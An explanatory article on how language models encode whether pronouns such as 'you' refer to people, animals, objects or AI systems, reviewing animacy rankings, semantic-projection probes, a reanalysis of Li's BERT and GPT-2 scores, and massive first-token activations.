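# How language models represent whether "you" and other pronouns refer to people, animals, objects or AI systems

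## What animacy, pronoun reference and probes are

A speaker can say "You look tired" to a person, a dog, a car or a chatbot. In each case "you" has a different referent, the person or thing that a word picks out on a given occasion. A language model processing the sentence computes a long list of numbers for each word, based partly on the surrounding text. Do the numbers at "you" differ between the four cases, and if so, does the difference follow animacy, meaning how far the thing addressed counts as living, sentient or able to act?

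### Two rankings of animacy

Checking a model's numbers against animacy requires an independent ranking, and the two best-known rankings disagree about where people belong.

Linguists built one of them from grammar. In the Gudandji dialect of Wambaya, an Australian language, nouns for humans take one plural ending, nouns for other animate things take another, and nouns for inanimate things take none. English has softer preferences: with an animate owner, speakers favour "John's book" over "the book of John". Li (2025), in *Embedding derived animacy rankings offer insights into the sources of grammatical animacy*, collects these and similar cases, and Wechsler (2010), in *What 'you' and 'I' mean to each other*, adds that in many North American languages only pronouns and nouns for human beings have plural forms. Both reproduce an ordering that the linguist Greville Corbett set out:

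speaker > addressee > third person > kin > human > animate > inanimate

The addressee is whoever or whatever the speaker is talking to, so the top three places correspond to grammatical person: first ("I"), second ("you") and third ("she", "it"). Li connects the order with the egophoricity principle, which holds that things count as more animate the more they resemble the speaker, so speakers rank themselves highest. *Animacy and egophoricity* (2008), one of the papers behind that principle, closely links animacy's role in grammar to statistical regularities in discourse.

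According to *Exploring the sources of animacy distinctions*, a conference paper in historical linguistics, some scholars consider the hierarchy a true universal, but research on the history of several animacy markers has found that some of them did not originally mark animacy. The hierarchy may therefore reflect several unrelated historical processes rather than a single mental scale that a language model could have learned.

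Psychologists produced the other ranking by asking people. Radanović, Westbury and Milin (2016), in *Quantifying semantic animacy*, measured animacy in Serbian and English and concluded that it is a continuous aspect of meaning. Their English set held 72 nouns. Joshua VanArsdall and Janell Blunt later collected ratings of 1,200 concrete nouns from about 1,500 native speakers of English, including a scale from non-living to living. Westbury (2023), in *Why are human animacy judgments continuous rather than categorical?*, set the averages side by side on a scale of 100:

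| Category of noun | Animacy, 2016 ratings | Living or non-living, 2022 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 79.8 | 96.2 |
| Humans | 60.0 | 92.6 |
| Imaginary beings | 64.2 | 49.1 |
| Plants | 51.0 | 59.7 |
| Artifacts | 33.0 | 17.1 |

Animals score higher than humans in both columns, the reverse of the grammatical order, but the size of the gap is less certain. The 2016 comparison rests on nine animal words and eleven human ones, and accounts of its ratings conflict. Li reports that "baby" and "giraffe" both averaged above 95, whereas Westbury, who co-wrote the study, puts both at about 50. In the larger 2022 set, the gap is 3.6 points in the table but only 1.4 in Westbury's running text, where mammals and birds score 94.0. The safe reading is that English speakers rate animals level with humans or somewhat above them.

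Both sets of ratings cover only nouns, so neither includes a rating for "you" or any other pronoun. Anyone who compares pronouns with the human ranking has to assume that a pronoun has the same rating as the person or thing it refers to.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "animacy". Félix, Poirier and Pandeirada (2023), in *Is "earth" an animate thing?*, note that researchers have used it to mean being human, moving and pursuing goals under one's own power, or being alive. They defined it as being alive and had younger and older British adults rate 500 words. The two age groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98, and the groups disagreed mostly about borderline cases such as "egg", which the older group classed as animate and the younger group as inanimate.

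Biology does not settle how animate such things are in language. *When a Stone Tries to Climb up a Slope*, a study of how people choose referring expressions, locates animacy in people's mental representations of things, not in the things themselves. It notes that machines, vehicles and companies behave linguistically as more animate than books and tables. Westbury mentions that some stones are grammatically animate in Cree. The car in the opening example may therefore rank above the bottom of the scale, and the chatbot's place is even harder to determine in advance. The 2016 raters gave "computer" 52.2, close to "snow" at 51.0, but "robot" only 33.1, years before conversational AI systems were in common use.

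### How "I" and "you" get their referents

"I" refers to whoever is speaking and "you" to whoever is being spoken to. Linguists call such words indexicals, meaning that their referents depend on the speech situation. Third-person pronouns usually get their referents from an antecedent, an earlier expression in the text. In "Maria fed the dog because it was hungry", the antecedent of "it" is "the dog". English third-person pronouns also hint at animacy, since "she" normally refers to a person and "it" normally does not, although people call ships "she" and dogs "it". "You" has the same form whether the addressee is a surgeon or a stone. This makes it a good test, because if a model's numbers at "you" differ with the addressee's animacy, the difference must have come from context.

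According to Wechsler, an addressee who hears "you" takes herself to be the referent, a step philosophers call self-ascription. Everyone else, including an eavesdropper, has to infer how the addressee will take it. Wechsler supports this with evidence from children below about four and from children with autism, who tend to reverse "I" and "you". The theory is about humans, but a model processing a story in which a woman talks to her dog is in much the same position as the eavesdropper, because only the text can indicate who is being addressed.

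Plural "you" is one of several uses of "you" that can spoil an experiment that ignores them. It can refer to several addressees or to an addressee plus people who are not present, as when someone asks a single philosopher "How do you guys handle promotions over in Philosophy?" (Wechsler's example). Surveys of some 500 languages have found no plural pronoun reserved for addressees alone. If a woman asks her husband "Are you two coming?" while he holds the dog's lead, "you" refers to a person and an animal, so it has no single level of animacy.

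Generic "you" refers to people in general. "You get tired on long drives" is a claim about drivers, even when the speaker is talking to a car. A test sentence that allows this reading would produce a human-like result whatever the addressee.

Inside quoted speech, "you" refers to whoever or whatever the speaker is addressing, not to the reader. In *Tom patted the bonnet and said, "You look tired"*, "you" refers to the car. Indirect speech would use "it" instead, as in *Tom told the car that it looked tired*. Most written test material would have to quote speech in this way, so the referent of "you" depends on the narrator's earlier words, almost as the referent of "it" does.

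In a chat, who "you" refers to depends on whose turn it is. When a user writes "Can you shorten this?", "you" refers to the assistant. When the assistant replies "You asked for a shorter version", it refers to the user. The model receives the conversation as one continuous text with markers where each turn begins, and sometimes those markers are almost the only way to tell the two uses apart. If the user pastes in an email containing "you still owe me a reply", that "you" refers to whoever received the email, not the assistant.

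### From activations to an animacy score

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. "You" is normally a single token, while BERT, an older model, splits "anaconda" into several. The model assigns each token a starting vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector, partly by mixing in information from other tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. The starting vector for "you" is the same whether Tom is talking to a dog or a car, apart from any information about the token's position in the text, so differences due to the addressee can only build up as the layers bring in context.

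Models differ in which context they use to represent a token. BERT uses the words on both sides of it, while GPT-2, like the models behind most chatbots, uses only the words before it. In "You look tired, Rex", GPT-2's activation at "you" cannot reflect the name, because the name comes later. An experiment on this type of model therefore has to establish the addressee before the pronoun.

Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a layer produces the activations below (all of them invented for illustration):

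| Token | Activation | Animacy score |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (4, 6) | 7.2 |
| "horse" | (6, 4) | 6.8 |
| "rock" | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| "cup" | (3, 0) | 1.8 |
| "you", said to a dog | (4, 4) | 5.6 |
| "you", said to a person | (8, 1) | 5.6 |
| "you", said to a car | (3, 2) | 3.4 |

The two animal words average (5, 5) and the two object words average (2, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), an arrow pointing from objects towards animals. Dividing it by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives the animacy axis, (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length one. An activation's animacy score is its projection onto this axis, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. For "you" said to a dog, the score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6. Li used the same method, with animal and object nouns at the two ends, to rank pronouns as word types in BERT and GPT-2.

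The scores are easier to interpret when compared with the examples that defined the axis, because they have no natural zero and 5.6 does not mean "56 per cent animate". The animal words average 7.0 and the object words 2.0, so "you" lies 72 per cent of the way from objects to animals when said to the dog and 28 per cent when said to the car.

The person and the dog receive equal scores although their activations, (8, 1) and (4, 4), are far apart. The difference between them is perpendicular to the axis, so projection removes it. Activations at "you" can therefore differ between addressees without differing in animacy as this axis measures it.

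Comparing pronouns with nouns can also mislead because being a pronoun may itself shift the activation. If that shift is (−1, −1), whatever the referent, every "you" scores 1.4 points lower. The dog-directed "you" drops to 4.2, below the midpoint of 4.5 between the noun averages, and would now count as closer to the objects. The difference between the dog-directed and car-directed "you" stays at 2.2, because a constant shift cancels when one "you" is compared with another, though not when "you" is compared with "dog".

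The choice of examples also determines what the axis measures. Li put animals at the animate end. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) tested which nouns models prefer as continuations of a sentence, and restricted the animate nouns to words for persons to contrast intentional agents with inanimate causes. An axis built from "farmer" and "detective" would point in a somewhat different direction from one built from "dog" and "horse", and could rank the same pronouns differently.

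A probe is a simple measurement or classifier that reads a property from activations. Projection onto an axis is one form. Another common form is a linear classifier, which learns a weight for each number in the activation so that the weighted sum best separates examples that a researcher has labelled. The learned weights can fit those examples but fail on new ones. Westbury fitted a flexible statistical model to the 72 nouns of 2016, starting from 300 components of an older type of word vector that is fixed for each word. The final version used two components and accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in the ratings, but when applied to a dictionary of 67,717 words, it ranked "disclaims", "threes" and "clientless" among the ten most animate. A second model, based on how close each word's vector lay to those of category names such as "animal" and "insect", explained 27 per cent of the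 variation in the living/non-living ratings, and nearly as much, 24 per cent, on words kept out of the fitting.

A probe can detect two kinds of animacy from a pronoun. Type-level animacy is the animacy a word usually has across its uses, and one way to estimate it is to average the word's activations over many sentences. Token-level animacy is the animacy of the referent in one particular text. Here "token" means a single occurrence of a word, not the unit of text a model processes. "Peanut" has low type-level animacy, but a peanut that sings and falls in love in a story has high token-level animacy. If 29 of 30 sampled sentences address people and one addresses a car, the average activation for "you" will barely reflect the car.

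If a probe can separate "you" said to dogs from "you" said to cars in sentences it was not trained on, the activation contains information that distinguishes the two, but that information may not be about the referent. Layers mix in information from earlier words, so a trace of "dog" could reach "you" just because the word was nearby. For example, a text might describe a dog asleep in the garage while Tom turns to the car and says "You look tired". If a higher score means "dog", a probe that tracks the referent should give a low score here, while one that tracks the nearby noun may give a high score.

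Even when a probe's score follows the referent, the probe may have found information that plays no part in what the model writes next. Punzo and colleagues observe that earlier work on animacy in language models relied mainly on the models' behaviour and representations and did not examine the causal mechanism. Examining it requires an intervention, in which researchers change an activation or a component of the model and see whether the output changes. They can also search for a circuit, the subset of components and connections that causally supports one behaviour. For "you", researchers might push the activation towards the animate end of the axis and check whether the probabilities of "paws" and "brakes" change later in the sentence. If neither does, the score may describe the activation correctly without helping to explain the text the model produces.

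## Placing pronouns on an animacy scale

The animacy score applies semantic projection, a method that cognitive scientists first tried on much simpler word vectors. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) asked whether a vector learned only from which words occur together contains specific knowledge, such as how big or how dangerous an animal is. Dolphins and alligators are similar in size, but alligators are much more dangerous to people, and a single measure of how similar the two words are cannot express both facts.

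### From "small" and "big" to animals and objects

Grand and colleagues drew a separate line through the space of word vectors for each property. For size, they chose three words for one end ("large", "big", "huge") and three for the other ("small", "little", "tiny"), subtracted the vector of each small word from the vector of each big one, and averaged the nine differences. Projecting the vector for "horse" onto the resulting line gives an estimate of how big horses are. The vectors came from GloVe, an older system that gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

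The researchers then compared the projections with ratings from groups of 25 people for 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals by size. The median correlation was 0.47. The correlation was 0.94 for first names by gender but −0.15 for cities by cost, so the method may not work for one property even if it works for another. When the researchers projected words onto only one end of the line, the median correlation fell to 0.06, which suggests that both ends were necessary.

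The direction of a line also depends on the words chosen for its ends. In an earlier version of the study, *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), each of the nine lines for a property lay on average 57 degrees from the mean of the other eight. Lines for different properties were 84.5 degrees apart, or nearly perpendicular. The line from "tiny" to "huge" therefore points in broadly the same direction as the line from "small" to "big", but either one alone would be a rough measure of size.

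The 17 properties in that study did not include animacy. Li added it and used example nouns instead of antonyms to mark the ends of the scale, with animals at one end and objects at the other. Li also replaced the fixed vectors with activations from BERT and GPT-2.

The nouns came from the most frequent animal, human and object words in WordNet, a lexical database. Li removed doubtful cases such as "god" and words with too few example sentences, which left 47 animal nouns, 46 human nouns and 46 object nouns. Nearly all the object nouns name parts of the landscape or the sky, such as "beach", "boulder", "lagoon", "rainbow" and "valley", and none name tools, vehicles or machines. The inanimate end of Li's axis is therefore closer to "scenery" than to "thing", so the axis is little help in deciding where a car or a chatbot should fall. It may also pick up other differences between animals and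 scenery, such as size.

The pronoun set has 31 forms:

| Grammatical person | Forms |
|---|---|
| First (10) | I, me, my, mine, myself, we, us, our, ours, ourselves |
| Second (5) | you, your, yours, yourself, yourselves |
| Third (16) | he, him, his, himself, she, her, hers, herself, it, its, itself, they, them, their, theirs, themselves |

The second-person average covers five forms, so it does not measure "you" alone. The third-person average combines "she" and "it", even though the contrast between them is the only one among English pronouns that depends largely on animacy. Li also did not separate singular "you" from plural "you".

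For every word, Li drew up to 30 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts from 1961, and checked the pronoun sentences by hand to remove cases such as "mine" in "coal mine". The calculation then has three steps, repeated at each layer:

1. Record the word's activation in each sentence. If the model splits the word into several tokens, average their activations.
2. Average over the sentences, which leaves one vector per word.
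3. Project each word's vector *w* onto the animacy axis, which runs from O, the average vector of the object nouns, to A, the average vector of the animal nouns: score = *w* · (A − O) / ‖A − O‖, where ‖A − O‖ is the length of A − O.

Each word gets one type-level score per layer. Averaging the activations and then projecting the average gives the same score as projecting each activation and averaging the results, so a single sentence with a very large score can shift the word's overall score.

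### The rankings in BERT

The scores in Li's tables have the opposite sign from what the equation above implies. Under that equation, the animal average must exceed the object average, because the gap between them equals the length of A − O, which cannot be negative. In the published table, however, animals average −5.04 and objects 4.47 at layer 3 of BERT, and according to the figure captions, lower scores mean higher animacy. Perhaps the code subtracted in the opposite order. The rankings still hold if lower scores are read as more animate.

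The BERT columns for animals and humans also appear to be misaligned. As printed, animals at layer 3 have a mean of −5.04 and a standard deviation (how widely the words spread around their mean) of −1.44, but a standard deviation cannot be negative. The numbers would make sense if the four columns were the animal mean, the human mean, the animal standard deviation and the human standard deviation, in that order. Humans would then average −1.44, between animals and objects, which agrees with Li's text.

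With these corrections, animals rank above humans and humans above objects at every layer of BERT. This order is closer to the human ratings than to the grammatical hierarchy, although the scale is biased towards animals because the same nouns define its animate end. Pronouns rank below human nouns, whereas the grammatical hierarchy places them above. Li found few differences between grammatical persons, mainly at layers 3 and 4, where second-person forms rank highest, third-person forms slightly lower and first-person forms lowest.

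Raw scores are hard to compare between layers because the distance between animals and objects changes. A more readable measure is the fraction of the way from the object average (0) to the animal average (1). For human nouns at layer 3, it is (4.47 + 1.44) / (4.47 + 5.04) = 5.91 / 9.51, or about 0.62. The positions below are arithmetic on Li's published means, and Li does not report them in this form:

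| BERT layer | Human nouns | Second person | Third person | First person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting vectors) | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

At layer 3 of BERT, second-person forms score higher on the animacy scale than first-person forms by about 5 per cent of the distance between objects and animals, and higher than third-person forms by about 1 per cent. By layer 12, second-person forms score the lowest of the three. These figures give little support to the idea that BERT represents addressees as more animate than speakers.

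A word unrelated to animals or scenery, such as "because", might land near 0.5 for that reason alone. Li's word list contains no such neutral words for comparison, so we can't tell whether pronouns near 0.5 are represented as "half animate" or are there for a reason unrelated to animacy.

The spread of the third-person scores suggests that an axis built from nouns detects very little animacy in BERT's averaged pronouns. If the axis measured the animacy of what pronouns usually refer to, "it", "its" and "itself" should lie well towards the objects and "he" and "she" well towards the humans. But the 16 third-person forms have a standard deviation of only 0.22 at layer 3, so the average of the three "it" forms can differ from the average of the other thirteen by at most about 0.55. That is 6 per cent of the distance from objects to animals, whereas human nouns are 62 per cent of that distance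 away from objects. "It" sometimes refers to animals and "they" often refers to things, which would narrow the gap between the pronouns, but hardly by that much.

### Why "I" stands out in GPT-2

GPT-2 ranks the three groups of nouns in the same order as BERT, except at layer 12, where objects score slightly above humans. Its pronoun scores are quite different from BERT's. From layer 3 to layer 11, "I" has the most animate score of any word in the study. Li points out that the egophoricity principle would predict this, since it ranks the speaker highest.

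Li's summary figures for GPT-2, with standard deviations in brackets, give reason for caution:

| GPT-2 layer | First person | Second person | Third person | Animals | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −6.15 (16.36) | −2.95 (4.87) | −3.89 (5.44) | −13.85 (6.99) | 8.16 (4.57) |
| 3 | −76.54 (180.76) | −35.88 (51.73) | −48.75 (56.67) | −48.80 (56.71) | −14.96 (16.95) |
| 11 | −101.87 (145.87) | −68.37 (44.32) | −77.91 (49.74) | −89.98 (47.77) | −27.23 (19.50) |
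| 12 | 1.73 (4.39) | 1.80 (1.71) | 1.61 (3.79) | −9.47 (4.91) | −0.43 (5.46) |

At layer 3, first-person pronouns average 1.82 on the scale from objects to animals, far beyond where animals fall. The standard deviation is more than twice the mean, which usually indicates that a few extreme values are pulling the average up.

If nine of the ten first-person forms had the same score and the tenth was lower, a mean of −76.5 and a standard deviation of 180.8 would put the tenth at about −591 and the others at about −19. On the scale from 0 to 1, the tenth would be at 17 and the others at 0.13, close to objects such as beaches and boulders, which average −15 before rescaling. No group of ten words with this mean and standard deviation can include a score below about −591. The real "I" is probably somewhat less extreme, in which case some of the other nine forms must differ from one another.

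By the same calculation, if "you" alone accounts for the spread among the five second-person forms, it scores about −128 and the other four score about −13. "You" would then appear more than three times as far from the objects as the average animal, while "your" and "yourself" would score about the same as the objects.

Li's ranks also suggest that a few extreme words skew the pronoun mean. At layer 3, the mean for all 31 pronouns is −55.6, which looks more animate than the mean for human nouns, −42.5. But when Li compared the words by rank, which limits the influence of extreme scores, human nouns ranked as more animate than pronouns. Both results can hold if most pronouns have unremarkable scores and a few have extremely negative ones.

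Egophoricity explains such a pattern poorly, because "me", "my" and "myself" also refer to the speaker. If GPT-2 represented speakers as exceptionally animate, those forms should rise along with "I".

#### Very large activations at the first token

A more likely cause is where "I" tends to occur in a text. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few numbers inside these models are far larger than the rest. At one layer of Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median 0.2. The huge values appear suddenly after an early layer, stay almost constant through the middle layers and shrink towards the end. They occur only at particular tokens, and in some models, including GPT-2, only at the first token of the text.

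Values like these carry almost no information about the word at that position. When Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B with their average values, the model's accuracy on a set of standard tests went from 68.95 to 68.94 per cent. Setting the activations to zero reduced it to 36.75 per cent. The activations have to be large, but the model works equally well if they are the same for every text. Sun and colleagues suggest that the first token is a convenient place to store a constant because it is the only token that contributes to every later prediction in the text.

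Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, had already seen the consequences in GPT-2. They measured cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and equals 1 when the directions are identical. In layers 2 to 11, the average similarity between first-position tokens was above 0.99, against 0.623 for tokens elsewhere, so the activation of the first word points in almost the same direction whichever word it is.

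Later work traced the effect in GPT-2 to position. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) studied a closely related phenomenon, in which later tokens direct much of their attention to the first token. Removing the model's marker for the first position largely eliminated the effect, while cancelling the signal from the first token itself left it essentially unchanged. The massive values arise when the first layer transforms that positional marker. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes a similar jump at one layer, where the first token's values grow to hundreds or thousands of times those of other tokens.

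"I" often opens sentences. If Li gave GPT-2 each Brown Corpus sentence as a separate text, every opening "I" was a first token, and its enormous activation entered the average for the word. None of these papers examines Li's scores, and Li does not discuss massive activations, so the connection is an inference that nobody appears to have tested. The arithmetic is at least plausible. This example uses an invented score of −1,450 for each opening "I", chosen to show how few sentences are needed, and −19 for every other "I". If "I" opened 12 of its 30 sentences, its average would be −591. At the same values, two or three sentences opening with "you" would bring the average for "you" to around −128.

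Several details in Li's results fit this explanation:

- The spread of the first-person scores jumps from 16 to 181 between layers 2 and 3 and drops from 146 to 4 between layers 11 and 12. Massive activations also appear abruptly and fade at the end.
- "I" keeps a fairly stable score from layer 3 to layer 11, as a near-constant value would.
- Subject forms such as "I" and "he" score as more animate in GPT-2 than object forms such as "me" and "him", and subject forms are the ones that open sentences.
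- BERT shows no comparable effect for "I". BERT's input normally begins with a special marker, so no ordinary word occupies first place, whereas GPT-2's input usually has no such marker.

The first tokens may also have distorted the axis. In an invented example, one number in the activation is 3,000 at the first position and 0 everywhere else, and animal nouns open 3 per cent of their sentences while object nouns open 1 per cent. That number then averages 90 for animal nouns and 30 for object nouns, a difference of 60. If the real differences between animals and objects add up to 20 in another direction, the "animacy axis" mostly reflects whether a noun comes first in the text. Real differences between nouns would then have less effect on where they fall on the axis. This might explain why Li found a clear gap between animals and humans in GPT-2 at layers 1, 2, 10 and 11 but not at layers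 3 to 9.

The first-position explanation fits some of the evidence less well. In GPT-2, the noun "ant" also has a stable and highly animate score from layer 3 to layer 11, and "pond" looks more animate than "ponds". Singular nouns like these seldom open an English sentence, because an article usually comes before them. A rare word may have far fewer than 30 sentences, so one unusual sentence would strongly affect its score. But "ant" was also the most animate animal noun in BERT, where first position cannot be the reason.

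It is also unclear why "I" stands out so much from "he" and "they", which begin many sentences too. Spelling may partly explain the difference. GPT-2 distinguishes capital letters, and "I" is the only one of the 31 forms spelled the same way at the beginning of a sentence as in the middle. A search for exact lowercase forms such as "he" would therefore miss them at the start of sentences, where a search for "I" would still find it. Li's code is public and would need to be checked to confirm that the sampling worked this way.

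Rerunning the code could settle whether first position explains the high score of "I". A researcher would record the position of every sampled token, remove all the first tokens, rebuild the axis and compare the scores. If first position is the cause, "I" should fall to roughly the level of "me" and the spread of the first-person scores should shrink sharply. If "I" still scores highest, the egophoric reading is worth examining further.

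### Getting a usable score for a pronoun

A study of "you" can exclude first tokens without losing information about the addressee. No words precede a first token, so GPT-2's activation is identical in every text that opens with "You", whoever or whatever the addressee is. The study must also exclude first-token occurrences of the nouns that define the axis, or they will distort it.

Researchers can also put a sentence before each example so that the pronoun no longer comes first. In an experiment on addressees, that sentence can identify who the speaker is addressing. Adding only a neutral start marker may work too, though models differ. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B has its massive activations at the first full stop, not at the opening word, and that they move to the start marker when one is added. But Sun and colleagues list the opening word among the places where Mistral-7B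 has them. The safest course is to measure the length of the activation at every position in the model under study and exclude the massive ones.

#### Vector length and dominant dimensions

Even away from the first token, a projection depends on an activation's length as well as its direction. An activation of length 100 at 60 degrees to the axis scores 50, while one of length 3,000 at 89 degrees, almost perpendicular to the axis, scores 52. Dividing each activation by its length before projecting removes this effect. The score becomes the cosine of the angle, which lies between −1 and 1, and the two examples score 0.50 and 0.02. The division has to come before averaging over sentences, because otherwise one very long activation among 30 would determine the direction of their average.

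The first tokens have to be removed before dividing by length. Their vectors point in nearly the same direction whatever the word, and dividing by length doesn't change a vector's direction.

A few dimensions can also dominate a comparison between activations. A dimension is one position in the list of numbers that makes up each activation, such as the 300th. Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from BERT's layer 11 and measured the similarity of word pairs again. The new values accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation in the old ones. When they removed three dimensions from GPT-2's layer 11, the figure was about 35 per cent. These tests used cosine similarity, not projection onto an axis, but projection has the same weakness if the axis gives a large weight to one of the dominant dimensions.

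Their most successful remedy was standardisation. For each dimension, the researcher subtracts the average over a large sample of tokens and divides by the standard deviation, so that all dimensions vary on the same scale. After this step, word similarities in almost all layers of the models agreed better with human judgments. Little information seems to be lost, at least in the last layer of GPT-2, where setting the dominant dimensions to zero hardly changed the model's predictions. The first tokens should be removed before standardising, since a few values in the thousands would inflate the standard deviation and shrink the ordinary differences in that dimension.

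#### Grammatical case and sentence position

Case is the difference between subject forms such as "he" and object forms such as "him". Li's set includes both, along with possessives and reflexives. Li did not control for the role each word played in its sentence, and lists this as a limitation of the study.

Role and position are hard to separate from animacy because the three are correlated in real text. Gregorio, Gay and colleagues (2025), in *The Cross-linguistic Role of Animacy in Grammar Structures*, labelled nouns for animacy in 11 languages from five families. More animate nouns tended to be agents (the participants who carry out the action) and to come early in the clause, though they were not necessarily grammatical subjects. Personal pronouns did not simply continue the pattern of highly animate nouns. A probe trained on ordinary sentences could therefore learn "early in the clause"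 or "does the action" and still appear to rank nouns by animacy. It might then score "you" higher in "You broke the vase" than in "The vase cut you", even though both sentences address the same person.

Statistically removing all information about position could also remove some real information about animacy. It is safer to use a balanced set of sentences, in which each kind of addressee appears equally often with "you" as subject and as object, and with the same number of words before the pronoun. This is easier for "you" than for most English pronouns because its subject and object forms are identical. Comparing "I" with "me" always mixes case with word form, since they are different words.

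#### Medians, single words and neutral words

With one first-person form at −591 and nine at −19, the mean is −76.5, which is not close to any of the ten scores. The median is −19, which is accurate for nine of the words. Medians are equally useful for the sentences containing a single word. In the invented example of "I", 12 sentences score −1,450 and 18 score −19, so the median is −19. A researcher who compared that with the mean of −591 would notice the problem at once.

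Each pronoun should have its own score, even if category averages are also reported. "You" should be scored separately from "yourselves", and "it" should never be averaged with "she". The gap between "it" and "she" is also a simple check on the axis. If the axis cannot separate those two words, a small difference between two uses of "you" will be hard to interpret. Scoring neutral words such as "because" and "of" would add a second check by showing where words fall on the scale when animacy does not apply to them.

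A single axis may also be too coarse. *semantic-features* (2025) presents a tool for another approach, in which a small neural network learns to convert BERT's activation for a word in context into values for features that people have described or rated. "You" said to a person and "you" said to a dog could then receive different feature values even if their overall animacy scores were equal. The network would still need testing on pronouns whose referents are known, because it may fail for "you" even if it works for "dog".

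## Changing the referent while keeping the pronoun the same

An average over many uses of "you" cannot show whether a model's activations depend on the addressee. Suppose 27 of 30 sampled sentences address people and three address cars. In one model, every "you" has an animacy score of 5.5, while in another, "you" scores 6 when said to a person and 1 when said to a car, which also averages 5.5. Word-level scores like Li's would be the same for both models. To distinguish them, a researcher has to keep the word the same, change what it refers to and score each use separately.

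### Living machines and peanuts in love

Psychologists ran this kind of experiment with nouns before anyone tried it on language models. In 2006, Mante Nieuwland and Jos van Berkum gave Dutch speakers short stories in which objects behaved like people. They measured the N400, a brain response that is larger when a word fits its context badly. After a story about a peanut that danced and sang about a girl, "the peanut was in love" produced a smaller N400 than "the peanut was salted", because the story had changed what people expected of the peanut.

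Coll Ardanuy, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Living Machines*, looked for similar cases in nineteenth-century books. They selected 593 sentences containing words for machines, and specialists judged that 201 of them presented the machine as animate. The researchers then hid the machine word, had BERT predict the missing word, and calculated what share of the predictions, weighted by probability, were living things. For a sentence asking why one should say that the machine "does not live", the top predictions included "man", "person" and "child".

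With the neighbouring sentences included, the gap-filling method reached an F-score of 0.77, compared with 0.71 for the best classifier trained on labelled examples. The F-score falls with both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. On a collection of mostly ordinary stories, the gap-filling method did worse, scoring 0.81 against 0.95 for a classifier that saw only the noun phrase. The noun is nearly enough to judge animacy when a thing has its usual animacy, but much less so when a writer portrays a machine as alive.

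The method would not work on "you" without changes, because it automatically counts personal pronouns such as "she" and "yourselves" as animate. If a researcher hid the "you" in a sentence addressed to a stone, BERT would probably predict "you", and the method would score the stone as animate.

*When Language Models Fall in Love* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2023) repeated the brain experiments on ten English models from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families, the largest with about 30 billion parameters. It used surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, in place of the N400. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6.

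In one set of 60 stories, a nurse comforts either a sailor or an oar after a boating accident. By the third mention, people's N400 responses to "oar" were no longer distinguishable from their responses to "sailor". The models' surprisal at "oar" also fell steeply, but by then most models still found it significantly more surprising than "sailor". Only the largest showed no difference. That result is weak evidence about animacy, because a model can raise the probability of any word that has already appeared.

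Another set of stories avoids the repetition. In one, a diamond talks, eats erasers and likes to sing, and the last sentence describes it as either "foolish" or "valuable". The large models assigned lower surprisal to the adjective suited to a living character in over 90 per cent of the stories. Without the story, average surprisal was lower for adjectives like "valuable".

#### The same result from a list of words

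*Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?* (Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen, 2023) showed that a model may need little more than averaged word vectors to pass this test. The researchers first gave the original Dutch stories to six models. The story reduced or removed the usual preference for phrases like "salted" in all six models, and reversed it in two. They then tried a much cruder method, averaging the fixed vectors of all the words in the story so far and measuring whether the average was closer to "in love" or to "salted". Two of the three sets of word vectors produced the full reversal.

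An average of word vectors contains no information about who did what. A story that used the same words to say that the woman sang and the peanut lay in a bowl would have the same average. So a model's preference for "in love" does not show that it represents the peanut as animate.

Hanna and colleagues tried to limit this problem with 10,000 very short prompts, each with a single clue, such as "The chair spoke and began to". They compared the model's probabilities for the next word with those after "The chair began to" and after a human version such as "The woman began to". They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become less alike. In every model, adding "spoke" moved the predictions towards those for the human version. In the OPT models, and weakly in LLaMA, the predictions ended up closer to those for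 the human version than to those for "The chair began to".

Part of that shift probably came from the phrase "spoke and began to", whatever its subject. When Hanna and colleagues changed the prompt to "After it spoke, the chair began to", no model's predictions were closer to the human version than to the plain chair. The clue that the chair had spoken still moved the predictions toward the human version.

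### What newer studies add

In *Animate, or Inanimate, That Is the Question for Large Language Models*, Pucci, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2025) gave similar stories to seven chat models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral. Some models did not provide word probabilities, so the researchers asked the models for a surprise rating from 0 to 30. GPT-4 gave a rating of 27 when a museum visitor asked a map for directions, and 6 when the map made a joke several sentences later. As in the earlier study, only the largest models stopped distinguishing between objects and people by the third mention.

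These ratings are harder to interpret than surprisal. The instruction, "Choose a surprising value from 0 to 30", could also mean "pick an unexpected number". A rating is also text the model generates about a story, so it may not match the probabilities the model would assign to the story's words. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

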